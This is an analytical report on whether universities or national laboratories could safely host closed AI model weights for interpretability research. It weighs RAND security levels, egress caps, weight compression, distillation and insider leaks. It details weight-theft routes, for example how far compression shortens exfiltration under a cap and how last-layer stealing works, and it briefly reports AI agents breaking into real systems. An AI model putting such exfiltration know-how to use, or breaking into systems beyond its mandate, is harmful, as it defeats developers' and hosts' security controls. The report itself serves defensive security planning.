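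Under the draft, developers would choose which models needed SL5 protection. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, so a retired model would probably not qualify. If a model did qualify, the ban on outside network connections would rule out a remote service like NDIF, whatever the policy on code. The host would have to be more like the purpose-built data centre that RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes than a shared university cluster.

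### What a pilot would have to show

NDIF does not appear to have hosted a closed model, or announced negotiations to host one, since Bau's memo of July 2024. It may have held private talks. But it still describes its purpose as experiments on open systems, and all 11 members of its 2025 advisory board work at universities. An organization hosting closed weights would also want advisers experienced in protecting valuable secrets.

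The government has also been looking for hosts, but for open-weight models. In March 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked companies whether they could run these models for CAISI's evaluations, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

NDIF could test much of the deposit process without any developer's help by treating Llama-3.1-405B as if it were secret. It could block access to the parameters, replace the layer names and admit only approved users. It could invite security specialists to try to steal the weights or read another user's experiment. Because the weights are public, NDIF could check how much of the model the attackers had recovered. It could also ask interpretability researchers to repeat published experiments under these restrictions and record which ones no longer worked.

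The next step would be a pilot with a retired closed model small enough for the existing server. The pilot would have to show that the developer's code could work with NNsight and how much time the developer's engineers spent on this. The developer and the host would also have to agree on what researchers could publish about the architecture. At least one outside group should produce a result that it could not have obtained through the developer's API or from an open-weight model. If nobody could do that, the deposit would not be worth the risk to the weights.

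## Whether universities and national laboratories could resist state attackers

The risk of depositing weights depends on who wants to steal them and how well the host can defend them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels to help companies and governments discuss this. Each level describes a system that could probably stop a certain class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what it requires |
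|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Modern cloud services, a second factor at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights kept on servers instead of laptops, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, constant test attacks, two independent layers of defence |
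| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Limits on output built into the hardware, secure enclaves where available, four layers of defence |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight layers of defence |

RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. They include finding unknown software flaws, cracking passwords, tampering with equipment before delivery, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Another is to steal an additional, less secure copy of the data, which RAND warns is possible even if the main system has excellent security. Critics fear a deposit would be such a copy.

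Spending more on one kind of defence does not make up for neglecting another. RAND judged that eight of the 38 attack methods were probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states. A host could therefore protect itself well against criminals and still be vulnerable to those eight methods.

These judgements came mainly from interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more about ordinary attackers than about states. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The scale is therefore more useful for comparing hosts than for predicting whether one would withstand a particular attack.

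### What SL5 would require

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker more specifically. They assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use access their state has built up over decades. The draft is meant to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. This first version mainly covers things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

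The machines would run on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any outside network. Weight Enclaves would be further isolated within it, including by a physical limit on how fast data could leave. A company could have Weight Enclaves at several sites but could not link them directly. A developer depositing a model under these rules would have to bring it on encrypted drives, much as OpenAI brought o3 to Los Alamos in briefcases.

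The building rules are adapted from those for SCIFs, which are secure facilities for handling classified information. They allow no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling and normally no windows. Conditioned power lines would stop spies from using changes in electricity use to work out what the computers were doing. The rules ban wireless devices, and people would enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors. Two fully vetted people would have to be present at all times, and guards would have 5 to 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, depending on how staff stored the material.

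The chips are a harder problem because no host can buy suitable ones yet. SL5 requires AI chips that decrypt data only internally, themselves control what the host computer can read, encrypt their traffic with other chips and resist tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for some of these functions. Thiergart and colleagues advise organisations to start influencing chip designs years in advance, but a university that needs a few dozen GPUs for a deposit would have little influence over Nvidia.

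Screening incoming data would also be a particular burden for a research host. A prompt, dataset or program from outside could contain an attack on the model or the machines around it, so the draft requires everything to wait in an isolated area for screening. Researchers would constantly bring new material, and some of it would deliberately resemble an attack, because testing a model's safeguards is a common reason for studying it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best screening available does not stop sophisticated attackers.

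Nobody appears to have built an SL5 site. According to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, the project's team is still prototyping mock facilities. If holding frontier weights required SL5, no host would qualify, but no developer would either.

### How well developers protect their own copies

A fairer comparison is with developers' current security. Developers don't publish enough to establish how secure they are, so the available figures are outsiders' estimates.

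In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's SL2 rules out.

A year later, the 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. Both estimates come from people arguing for stronger security, who may be inclined to emphasise weaknesses. But Thiergart works with security staff from the main developers, and the two estimates are consistent if the companies improved during the year.

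The companies' own documents also suggest that the companies are not ready for a determined state. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 was the first model the company released under a stricter standard for preventing theft, but that standard did not aim to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. (Anthropic's safety levels are a separate scale from RAND's.) In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic accepts that the world's best-resourced attackers may one day target it, and it plans to complete most of its listed major security improvements by 1 July 2027.

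Anthropic already has some controls that resemble those in SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the company allows only approved programs to run and limits how much data can leave, but it enforces the data limit through the network, while SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

Other companies have promised less. Nevo found in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. These policies set minimums, so either company's actual security may be better.

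Anthropic has also made ordinary mistakes. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users reached its Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day the model's limited release began. The month before, Anthropic had accidentally exposed information about the model and, separately, the source code of its Claude Code program. The company is not known to have lost any weights in these incidents.

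Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, that publicly known thefts of weights are rare. Most documented copying has used the models' answers instead. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of training their own models on billions of tokens from American ones, probably with their government's knowledge.

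The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that developers' defences work. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Members of Congress are still asking for basic information. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to five developers in autumn 2026 asking about attempts to steal their weights. Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon to find the gaps in developers' security programmes, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*.

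If the estimates are right, the security of a host at SL3 would therefore roughly match that of a leading developer. But safety researchers often want a version of the model without its safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that such versions need more protection than the product on sale, and proposes protecting them against the state groups that SL4 is meant to stop. If developers adopted that rule, a host at SL3 would be secure enough to hold the ordinary version of a model, but not the version many researchers would ask to use.

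### University computing centres

Even SL3 would be difficult for an ordinary academic supercomputer to meet, because the machine is meant to serve many outside users. They log in from their own institutions, run code that nobody at the centre has read and move very large files. Many universities put their file-transfer machines on a special network segment outside the main campus firewall so that it doesn't slow the transfers. SL3, by contrast, requires that very few people and very little code be allowed near the weights.

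Universities that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the US government commonly have to follow a stricter standard, NIST SP 800-171, which RAND includes among its SL3 measures. Compliance is a useful start, but a university usually complies on a separate system for a few projects, which is little evidence that its shared supercomputer is equally secure. SL4 adds FedRAMP High, a much more demanding standard for cloud services that handle the government's most sensitive unclassified data.

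In May 2020, intruders disrupted academic supercomputers across Europe. The University of Edinburgh closed ARCHER, then the UK's national research supercomputer, to users for more than a week after discovering that intruders had compromised its login machines. All users had to replace their passwords and keys. Centres in Germany and Switzerland also shut out external users. The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure, a federation of research computing centres, reported that attackers were moving from one centre to the next with stolen credentials. In at least one case, they used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

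Ordinary criminals could have carried out this attack, which suggests that the affected centres were below SL3 at the time. An attack on a deposit could spread in the same way. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so a thief could steal a password at the weakest one and use it at the host. Many centres have since started requiring a second factor at login, which makes this much harder.

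States have also stolen from universities. In 2018, US prosecutors charged nine Iranians with breaking into accounts at 144 American universities and 176 elsewhere, partly for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The group allegedly took more than 30 terabytes of research material over several years, mainly by tricking professors into revealing their passwords. That averages about 100 gigabytes per university. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, so a host that watched its outgoing traffic would have a better chance of noticing a copy leaving one machine.

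A university could protect a deposited model much better on a separate machine that held nothing else. The machine could have its own storage and a handful of administrators, and researchers could reach it only through a narrow interface like NDIF's. This setup might reach SL3 if the university also paid for round-the-clock monitoring and regular test attacks by a strong outside team. The Delta supercomputer, where NDIF runs now, would not be suitable.

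### National laboratories

National laboratories have guards, cleared staff and long experience with foreign spies. However, their open science machines serve outside users over the internet, much as a university's do, and the Department of Energy's unclassified systems have a poor record of resisting state attackers.

In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and thousands of organisations installed it. The Department of Energy was among the victims, and press reports said officials had found suspicious activity at Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories. The department said the malware had reached only business networks and had not affected the essential security work of its nuclear weapons agency.

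In July 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before Microsoft had fully fixed it. Microsoft linked some of the attacks to Chinese state groups. The Department of Energy said the attacks had affected a very small number of its systems, including some at the nuclear weapons agency. The number was small partly because the department mostly used Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaw. Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, was also a target.

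In both cases the attackers got in through software the victims had bought from a reputable supplier. A deposit on an unclassified laboratory machine would be exposed to the same kind of attack, as would a deposit at a university or the developer's own copy.

Neither attack is known to have reached a classified network. These networks have no internet connection, which removes many of the easiest routes in, but attackers can still get in. In 2008, a flash drive plugged into a US military laptop in the Middle East carried a foreign intelligence agency's malware onto classified Pentagon networks. Senator Warner's second-hand remark about Mythos suggests that the software on classified networks may also be vulnerable to an attacker who gets inside, though he gave no details of the test.

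A classified laboratory network is still the strongest existing option for a deposit. It already has something close to the top-secret protection that RAND lists for SL5, but it lacks the chips that Thiergart and colleagues want. SL4 is therefore a more realistic target for the laboratories, and it would still be more secure than the developers themselves are by most estimates.

### Attackers who use AI

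RAND's scale dates from 2024, when sophisticated attacks required skilled people. The UK's AI Security Institute has since tracked how much of this work AI models can do alone. In December 2025, it reported that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from around a tenth in early 2024, and that the length of task they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the UK government had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to four months or less by mid-2026, and the institute's work on Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 confirmed the rapid progress.

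Test tasks are usually easier than real intrusions because nobody is defending the target, but AI agents have now broken into real systems too. The Hugging Face attack is the best-known case. Alper reports that Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its agents, and that Meta and Google have seen similar behaviour.

AI models that can find software flaws may make less capable attackers more dangerous to a host. RAND assumes that states have large stocks of unknown software flaws, and recommends SL4's four layers of defence partly for that reason. If a criminal group can use a model to find such flaws, a host that meets every SL3 requirement may no longer be safe from criminals.

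The host also has much less time to react. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. A supercomputing centre normally schedules updates around jobs that run for days, and a small security team may not read a warning within 10 hours.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, but Nevo expects defenders to be slower because they have to test and coordinate their changes. Developers have an advantage because they can use their newest models before anyone else. A host could ask for similar access as part of a deposit agreement. OpenAI already offers vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 that is more willing to do security work.

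Faster attacks also make isolation more valuable compared with installing software updates quickly. A model that can find a flaw in a web server within hours still has no direct way to reach a machine without a network connection, though isolation would also rule out remote experiments.

### The risk from one more copy

Depositing the weights would increase the chance of a theft even if the host were as secure as the developer. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the weights from the developer over some period and a 10% chance of stealing them from a less secure host. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both copies stay safe is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore 14.5%, almost three times the risk without a deposit.

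In general, if the risk is *p* at the developer and *h* at the host, a deposit adds *h*(1 − *p*) to the total risk. The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Risk at the developer | Risk at the host | Chance of at least one theft | Added by the deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 9.5 points |
| 5% | 5% | 9.75% | 4.75 points |
| 5% | 1% | 5.95% | 0.95 points |
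| 80% | 90% | 98% | 18 points |

The last row represents a powerful state that neither organisation can reliably stop. Even if such a state has an 80% chance of stealing the weights from the developer, the deposit removes most of the remaining 20% chance that they stay secret. Supporters of deposits might argue that an extra copy hardly matters when the state could steal from the developer anyway, but that is true only if the state is almost certain to succeed there.

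The risks would not be fully independent, because the developer and host might use the same flawed software. In the first example, though, this makes little difference, and the host's own security matters much more. The total risk could fall to 10%, the host's own risk, if the two thefts tended to happen together, and would be 15% if they never did.

Developers probably already have more than one copy of their weights. Amazon's Bedrock, for instance, runs closed models in several regions. If a developer's weights were at ten sites, each with an independent 0.5% risk of theft, the total risk would be 4.9%. An eleventh, equally secure site would raise it to 5.4%. A developer that accepts another cloud region for commercial reasons would find it hard to object to a host that was just as safe, but few universities could match a large cloud company's security.

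The formula also treats every theft as equally harmful, but a developer could reasonably accept a higher risk of theft for a retired model than for its newest one.

### Which hosts could hold which models

No university or national laboratory appears to have published an assessment of itself on RAND's scale. The levels below are rough judgements based on the evidence above, assuming the host spends heavily on security.

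| Host | Plausible level | Models it could reasonably hold |
|---|---|---|
| Shared university supercomputer | SL2 | Retired models that open-weight models have overtaken |
| Separate machine at a university, or at a laboratory outside its classified network | SL3 | Other retired models, and some older models still on sale |
| Classified laboratory network | SL4 | Most current models, including versions without safeguards |
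| Purpose-built SL5 site | None exists yet | Models with exceptional hacking abilities, or close to automating AI research |

The arrangement in the second row is the most useful for a neutral host. Academics could do remote white-box research on models with some commercial value, at roughly the level of security that developers seem to have. Foreign intelligence agencies could probably still steal those models if they tried hard, so a developer should deposit with such a host only models whose theft by a foreign state it could tolerate.

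The last row describes models that might currently be too dangerous for anyone to hold, including their developers. Refusing to deposit them would avoid the extra risk from the host's copy but leave the risk from the developer's own.

A realistic test attack would be much better evidence than these judgements. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and insiders' passwords to attack important AI systems. The host could put a 2-terabyte file of random numbers where the weights would go and challenge the attackers to steal it. They should also attack a comparable site at the developer with the same budget and time, because the developer has to decide whether the host is less safe than its own machines.

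If the attackers took the whole file without anyone noticing, the host would not be ready. A failed attack would be harder to interpret. Even after 20 independent failures, the success rate per attempt could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Making those 20 attempts would take five years at one exercise a quarter. Each would also involve far less than the years of work and $1 billion that Thiergart and colleagues expect from the most determined states.

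## Whether the weights could leak through researchers' queries

Researchers with ordinary accounts receive data from the machine that holds the weights, and a thief could use the same channel to copy the model a little at a time. The thief might be a dishonest researcher, a hacker with a researcher's password, or an intruder on the server who hides stolen data among normal results. Bau's memo and the draft SL5 standard both rely on an egress limit, which restricts how much data can leave the machine, to prevent this.

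### How long a copy would take

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, state the principle behind the limit: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The shortest possible time for a theft is therefore:

time = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

A 2-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy at 1 megabyte per second and about 6.3 years at 10 kilobytes per second.

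A thief could achieve these times only by using the host's entire allowance. Bau wanted a cap so low that copying the model would take all users' combined bandwidth for many months or years, which a vigilant host would notice. If 100 researchers share 10 kilobytes per second equally, each can download 8.6 megabytes a day, and one acting alone would need more than 600 years to copy the model.

The cap has to apply to the whole site, because a thief could get around per-account limits by using many accounts. Thiergart and colleagues also want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it still works if an attacker goes undetected. The cap does not stop people from carrying data out of the building.

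Anthropic described its own limits on outgoing data as preliminary when it introduced them. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May 2025.

A research host could cap outgoing data much more tightly than a company with millions of customers could. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a service that sends out about 1,000 gigabytes a day, enough to transmit a 1-terabyte model. A host capped at 10 kilobytes per second would send out less than 1 gigabyte a day. The deposited copy could therefore be safer from this kind of theft than the developer's own.

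The same paper proposes checking whether the model would have produced each answer, which leaves little room to hide data in the answers. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the room for hidden data to less than 0.5%, which would stretch the one-day theft to more than 200 days. But the check does not protect a system that reveals weights as part of its intended behaviour. A research host deliberately returns numbers from inside the model, so it would still have to block access to the parameters.

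### If the thief compresses the weights first

The size in the formula is the size of whatever the thief sends, which may be much smaller than the original file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker could shrink a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of ability, if the attacker then trained the copy further.

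| Permitted rate | Full 2 TB | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 1.4 days | 5.6 hours |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 14 days | 2.3 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 145 days | 23 days |
| 1 kilobyte per second | 63 years | 4 years | 231 days |

The right-hand column may be too pessimistic. Brown and colleagues' main tests used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and their evidence that larger models compress better comes from measuring errors in the compressed weights, not from running a restored model. Still, a host that wants a margin of years should not assume that a thief would send the weights uncompressed.

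Slower thefts are also easier to catch. If the host has a probability *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing after *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1% daily chance of detection and a cap of 10 kilobytes per second, a thief would almost certainly fail to copy the full file. The chance of success would be 23% with 16-fold compression and 79% with 100-fold compression. But a thief who used the whole allowance would leave none for the researchers, and somebody would probably complain within the 23 days needed to copy even the 100-fold compressed file.

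Brown and colleagues also found that forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that identify their owner, required few resources and were reasonably robust. A developer could put a different mark in the host's copy. If the weights were stolen, the mark could show which copy the thief had taken, though it would not prevent the theft.

### When the results are as large as the model

The SL5 draft says its cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs researchers need. If it isn't, the draft requires other controls. Text outputs are easily small enough, but a model's activations may not be.

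Llama 3.1 405B shows how quickly activations add up. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model 126 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers per token, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists the same figures. At two bytes per number, the layer outputs for one token take up:

126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 megabytes

The weights take up 810 gigabytes. A researcher who saved every layer's output for about 196,000 tokens would download the same amount of data. The model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so two long prompts could produce that much.

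This also applies to models other than Llama. As a rule of thumb, a conventional model has 12 × layers × width² parameters, and its layer outputs for one token contain layers × width numbers. Dividing the first by the second shows that the layer outputs for 12 × width tokens take up as much space as the weights, if both use the same number of bytes per value. The number of layers cancels out. For a width of 16,384, the result is 196,608 tokens.

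Researchers might also want more than layer outputs. Saving the neurons inside each layer would add 13.4 megabytes per token and reduce the 196,000 tokens to about 46,000. Attention maps grow with the square of the prompt's length. The map in Bau's example is tiny because the prompt is one word, but a full set for a 1,000-token prompt would take up about 32 gigabytes.

A download cap limits the number of bytes, regardless of what they contain, so a cap high enough to let a researcher download 810 gigabytes of activations would also let someone steal the weights. Bau claimed that researchers could do the full range of legitimate work with minimal downloads, but gave no figures. The claim is wrong for anyone who expects to download raw activations.

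### Research that fits under a cap

For most of this work, the researcher could analyse the raw activations at the host and download only a summary. NNsight already returns only the values she chooses to save. Thiergart and colleagues recommend combining results and extracting only the necessary information before anything leaves the Weight Enclave.

Tlaie and Farrell list several methods that need access to a model's internals but not a copy of its parameters. One is a probe, a classifier that could, for example, detect a user's politics from the activations. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the activations to shift the model's behaviour in some direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into features people can more easily interpret, and researchers have already used one on a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

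Fine-tuning can fit under a cap too. A common method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter, which stores the change to each block of weights as the product of two thin blocks. For a block of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 contains about 524,000 numbers instead of 268 million.

The table shows estimates of how much data would leave the host in experiments on Llama 3.1 405B, assuming two bytes per number, an adapter covering two such blocks in every layer, and an autoencoder with 131,072 features.

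| Experiment | What leaves the host | Approximate size | Time at 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on one layer | The probe and its accuracy | 33 kilobytes | 3 seconds |
| Trace an answer back to the prompt with gradients | One score per layer for each of 1,000 tokens | 252 kilobytes | 25 seconds |
| Steer the model | 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each | 2 megabytes | 3 minutes |
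| Fine-tune the model and test it at the host | Test scores | Under 10 kilobytes | 1 second |
| Fine-tune the model and take the adapter away | The adapter | 264 megabytes | 7 hours |
| Train a sparse autoencoder and leave it at the host | Short descriptions of 10,000 features | 10 megabytes | 17 minutes |
| Train a sparse autoencoder and take it away | The autoencoder | 8.6 gigabytes | 10 days |
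| Download every layer's output for a million tokens | Raw activations | 4.1 terabytes | 13 years |

A cap of 10 kilobytes per second would therefore allow a great deal of white-box research. The times assume that nobody else is downloading. If 100 researchers shared the cap equally, each could still download more than 200 probes a day, but an adapter would take a month and an autoencoder almost three years, so adapters and autoencoders would have to stay at the host.

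This adds to the host's work. Training an autoencoder on a billion tokens from one layer involves about 33 terabytes of activations, many times the size of the model. The host would need storage for them and spare processors for the training. It would also have to run more of the researchers' own code close to the weights, which the SL5 draft is meant to minimise.

The cap would hinder exploratory work most, because a researcher often wants to look through the raw numbers before deciding what to summarise. She could do some of this with small charts produced at the host. A remote desktop would be impractical, because even a 1 megabit per second video stream is more than 12 times the cap. A host could allow occasional larger downloads after a review, as long as it counted them towards the site's total.

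### What a few bytes can reveal

An egress limit controls how much data leaves, but not how valuable it is. A sentence describing an unusual design choice could be worth more to a competitor than a gigabyte of activations.

Researchers have already recovered part of a closed model from its ordinary outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes using normal API access to extract the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The extracted layer matched the real one except for certain mathematical transformations that cannot be determined from the outputs. The researchers also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends this work by looking for information about the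 layer beneath.

This falls far short of stealing a whole model. In Llama 3.1 405B, the corresponding layer holds roughly 2 billion parameters, or 0.5% of the total. But at two bytes per parameter, the layer is only about 4 gigabytes, which someone could extract in five days under a cap of 10 kilobytes per second. To prevent partial extraction, the host must limit which numbers it returns as well as how many.

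Rinberg and colleagues' 2026 paper gives a more striking example of how useful a few bits can be. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted a problem, asked the much stronger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions and revised its answer. Opus's replies totalled ten bits, slightly more than one byte. On problems that Haiku had first failed and a stronger model had solved, Haiku's revised answers were right 23% to 72% of the time on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on most of the harder ones.

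However, most of this improvement did not come from Opus. On school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 23% of its failures when Opus answered its questions and 19% when it answered them itself. On competition mathematics, Haiku did better without Opus. The experiment shows that a few bits can sometimes correct a mistake, but not that anyone could reproduce Opus from a handful of answers.

### Distillation

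Distillation is a more practical way to copy a model's abilities. A competitor collects many answers from the model and trains another model on them. The competitor never obtains the original weights. Brown and colleagues note that models trained this way typically perform significantly worse than the original.

An egress limit designed to protect the weights does little to stop distillation. Llama 3's vocabulary averages nearly four characters per token in English, so a billion tokens of text take up about 4 gigabytes, one five-hundredth of the size of a 2-terabyte model. Under a cap that made copying the full weights take 6.3 years, a billion tokens could leave in less than five days. Limits on individual accounts would help more. A researcher limited to 8.6 megabytes a day would need about 15 months to collect a billion tokens.

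Developers and governments were arguing about distillation well before anyone agreed to a deposit. In 2025 OpenAI said that China's DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI alleged abuse of its API but did not allege illegal access. US officials said they were looking into distillation by Chinese firms. In 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in their accusations against six Chinese companies.

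These disputes concern models that customers can already query. Someone who wants to distil such a model, by training a second model on its outputs, can buy access from the developer, so depositing it adds little risk. The added risk is greater if the model is unreleased or lacks its usual safeguards, or if researchers can download its activations or the scores it gives to possible next words. Activations and scores give the second model more to learn from than text alone.

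If a neutral host hides users' queries from the developer, the developer can't notice a distillation campaign, so the host would have to look for one itself. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing query patterns and banning the collection of data for distillation in the contract.

### How experts rate the risk

Hurel and colleagues rate several security risks in a matrix for each type of access an evaluator might have, and two of those risks are relevant here. The first is model theft, which they define as obtaining a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation. The second is capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about how the developer made the model to build something similar.

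| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and receiving outputs | Medium | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium |
| Changing the internals | Medium | Not applicable |
| System settings | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Training data | Not applicable | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium |
| Connected tools and surrounding software | Not applicable | Not applicable |
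| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low |

A high rating means the access is a primary way to carry out the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps but is not the main way to carry out the attack.

Reading the internals is the only type of access with a high rating for theft in the matrix, but this is weaker evidence against deposits than it first appears, because the category combines reading activations with reading the weights themselves. The main threat listed under it is directly copying the parameters, and a host that blocked access to the parameters and capped downloads would remove much of that threat. The matrix has no separate rating for this arrangement, although the report's recommended controls include secure enclaves and environments that don't allow exports.

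The ratings are also expert judgements, based on published research, reported incidents and the RUSI workshops. Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative rather than conclusive". They are useful for deciding which kinds of access need the most protection, but not for estimating how likely a theft is or how low a cap should be.

### Measuring what researchers need to download

Two measurements would do much more to settle the matter. The first is how much data useful research has to take out of the host. Interpretability researchers could repeat 100 published experiments on Llama 3.1 405B, keeping the computation at the host, and record how many bytes leave. The sample should include exploratory projects as well as final experiments, because exploratory work usually needs more data.

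The host could compare the total with the most it could safely allow. Suppose a developer wants the theft of a 2-terabyte model to take at least two years, by which time the model will have lost most of its value. The whole site could then send out:

- 2.7 gigabytes a day if the thief cannot compress the weights;
- 171 megabytes a day if the thief can compress them 16 times;
- 27 megabytes a day if the thief can compress them 100 times.

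If all the host's researchers together needed less than 27 megabytes a day, Bau's argument would hold even under the harshest of these assumptions. If they needed more than 2.7 gigabytes a day, a cap could not give the protection he wanted. Between those figures, whether a cap would work depends on how far someone could compress a very large model, which tests on small models cannot show.

The second measurement is how much a deposit would help someone imitate the model. Two teams could each train a smaller model with the same budget. One would use only text from an ordinary API, while the other could use anything the host let researchers download under the cap. The difference between the two models' abilities would show how much the deposit adds to the existing risk of distillation.

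Nobody appears to have published either measurement for a model of this size. NDIF could start with the first, because it already runs experiments on large open-weight models and could record the size of each result without keeping its contents.

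## Insider risk among host staff and visiting researchers

A cap on downloads does not stop an administrator from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive. The risk each insider poses depends on what they can access. The table assumes a host that runs experiments through an interface like NDIF's, blocks researchers from reading the parameters, and does not use secure enclaves.

| Group | What they could take | What they could alter |
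|---|---|---|
| Administrators who can reach the machines | The whole model, the developer's code, researchers' prompts and results | The weights, the experiment software, the list of approved users, the logs |
| Researchers who submit experiments | Anything the interface returns, and anything they remember | Their own runs, and other people's if the host fails to keep them apart |
| Outsiders using stolen credentials | Whatever the account's owner could take | Whatever the account's owner could alter |

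Tampering with an old model's weights could do more harm than stealing them, because an administrator who secretly changed them would spoil every later experiment on the model.

An outsider who steals an account gains all of its access, so administrators need much stronger login protection than researchers do. Hurel and colleagues include stolen credentials and "access persistence" among seven categories of risk from outside evaluation. Persistence is a familiar problem at universities, where a student may keep a working account for months after graduating. A host could set every account to expire when its project ends.

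### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights to academics and other researchers who applied, under a noncommercial licence. On 3 March, somebody posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them. The largest model had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 gigabytes, so it fitted easily on a laptop's drive.

Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the ones people already had. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller models on their own computers. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to criticise how it had released the model. Meta does not appear to have named the leaker, and nobody is known to have faced charges. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

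A deposit might make a leak much less likely by reducing the number of people who can copy the weights. Suppose that 100 researchers each receive a copy and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 63%. If the weights were deposited instead, the researchers would have no copy to leak, and if ten administrators could reach the weights and each carried the same 1% risk, the chance would be 9.6%. The 1% figure is invented for illustration.

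### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. He uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. A later indictment put the number above 1,000. According to the original indictment, he pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and saved it as PDFs before uploading it. The files described chips, networking equipment and the software that coordinates thousands of chips, but did not include a model's weights.

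Ding was also pursuing business in China, where a start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer and he founded his own company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's badge to make him seem to be at the office while he was in China. He left Google around the end of 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload.

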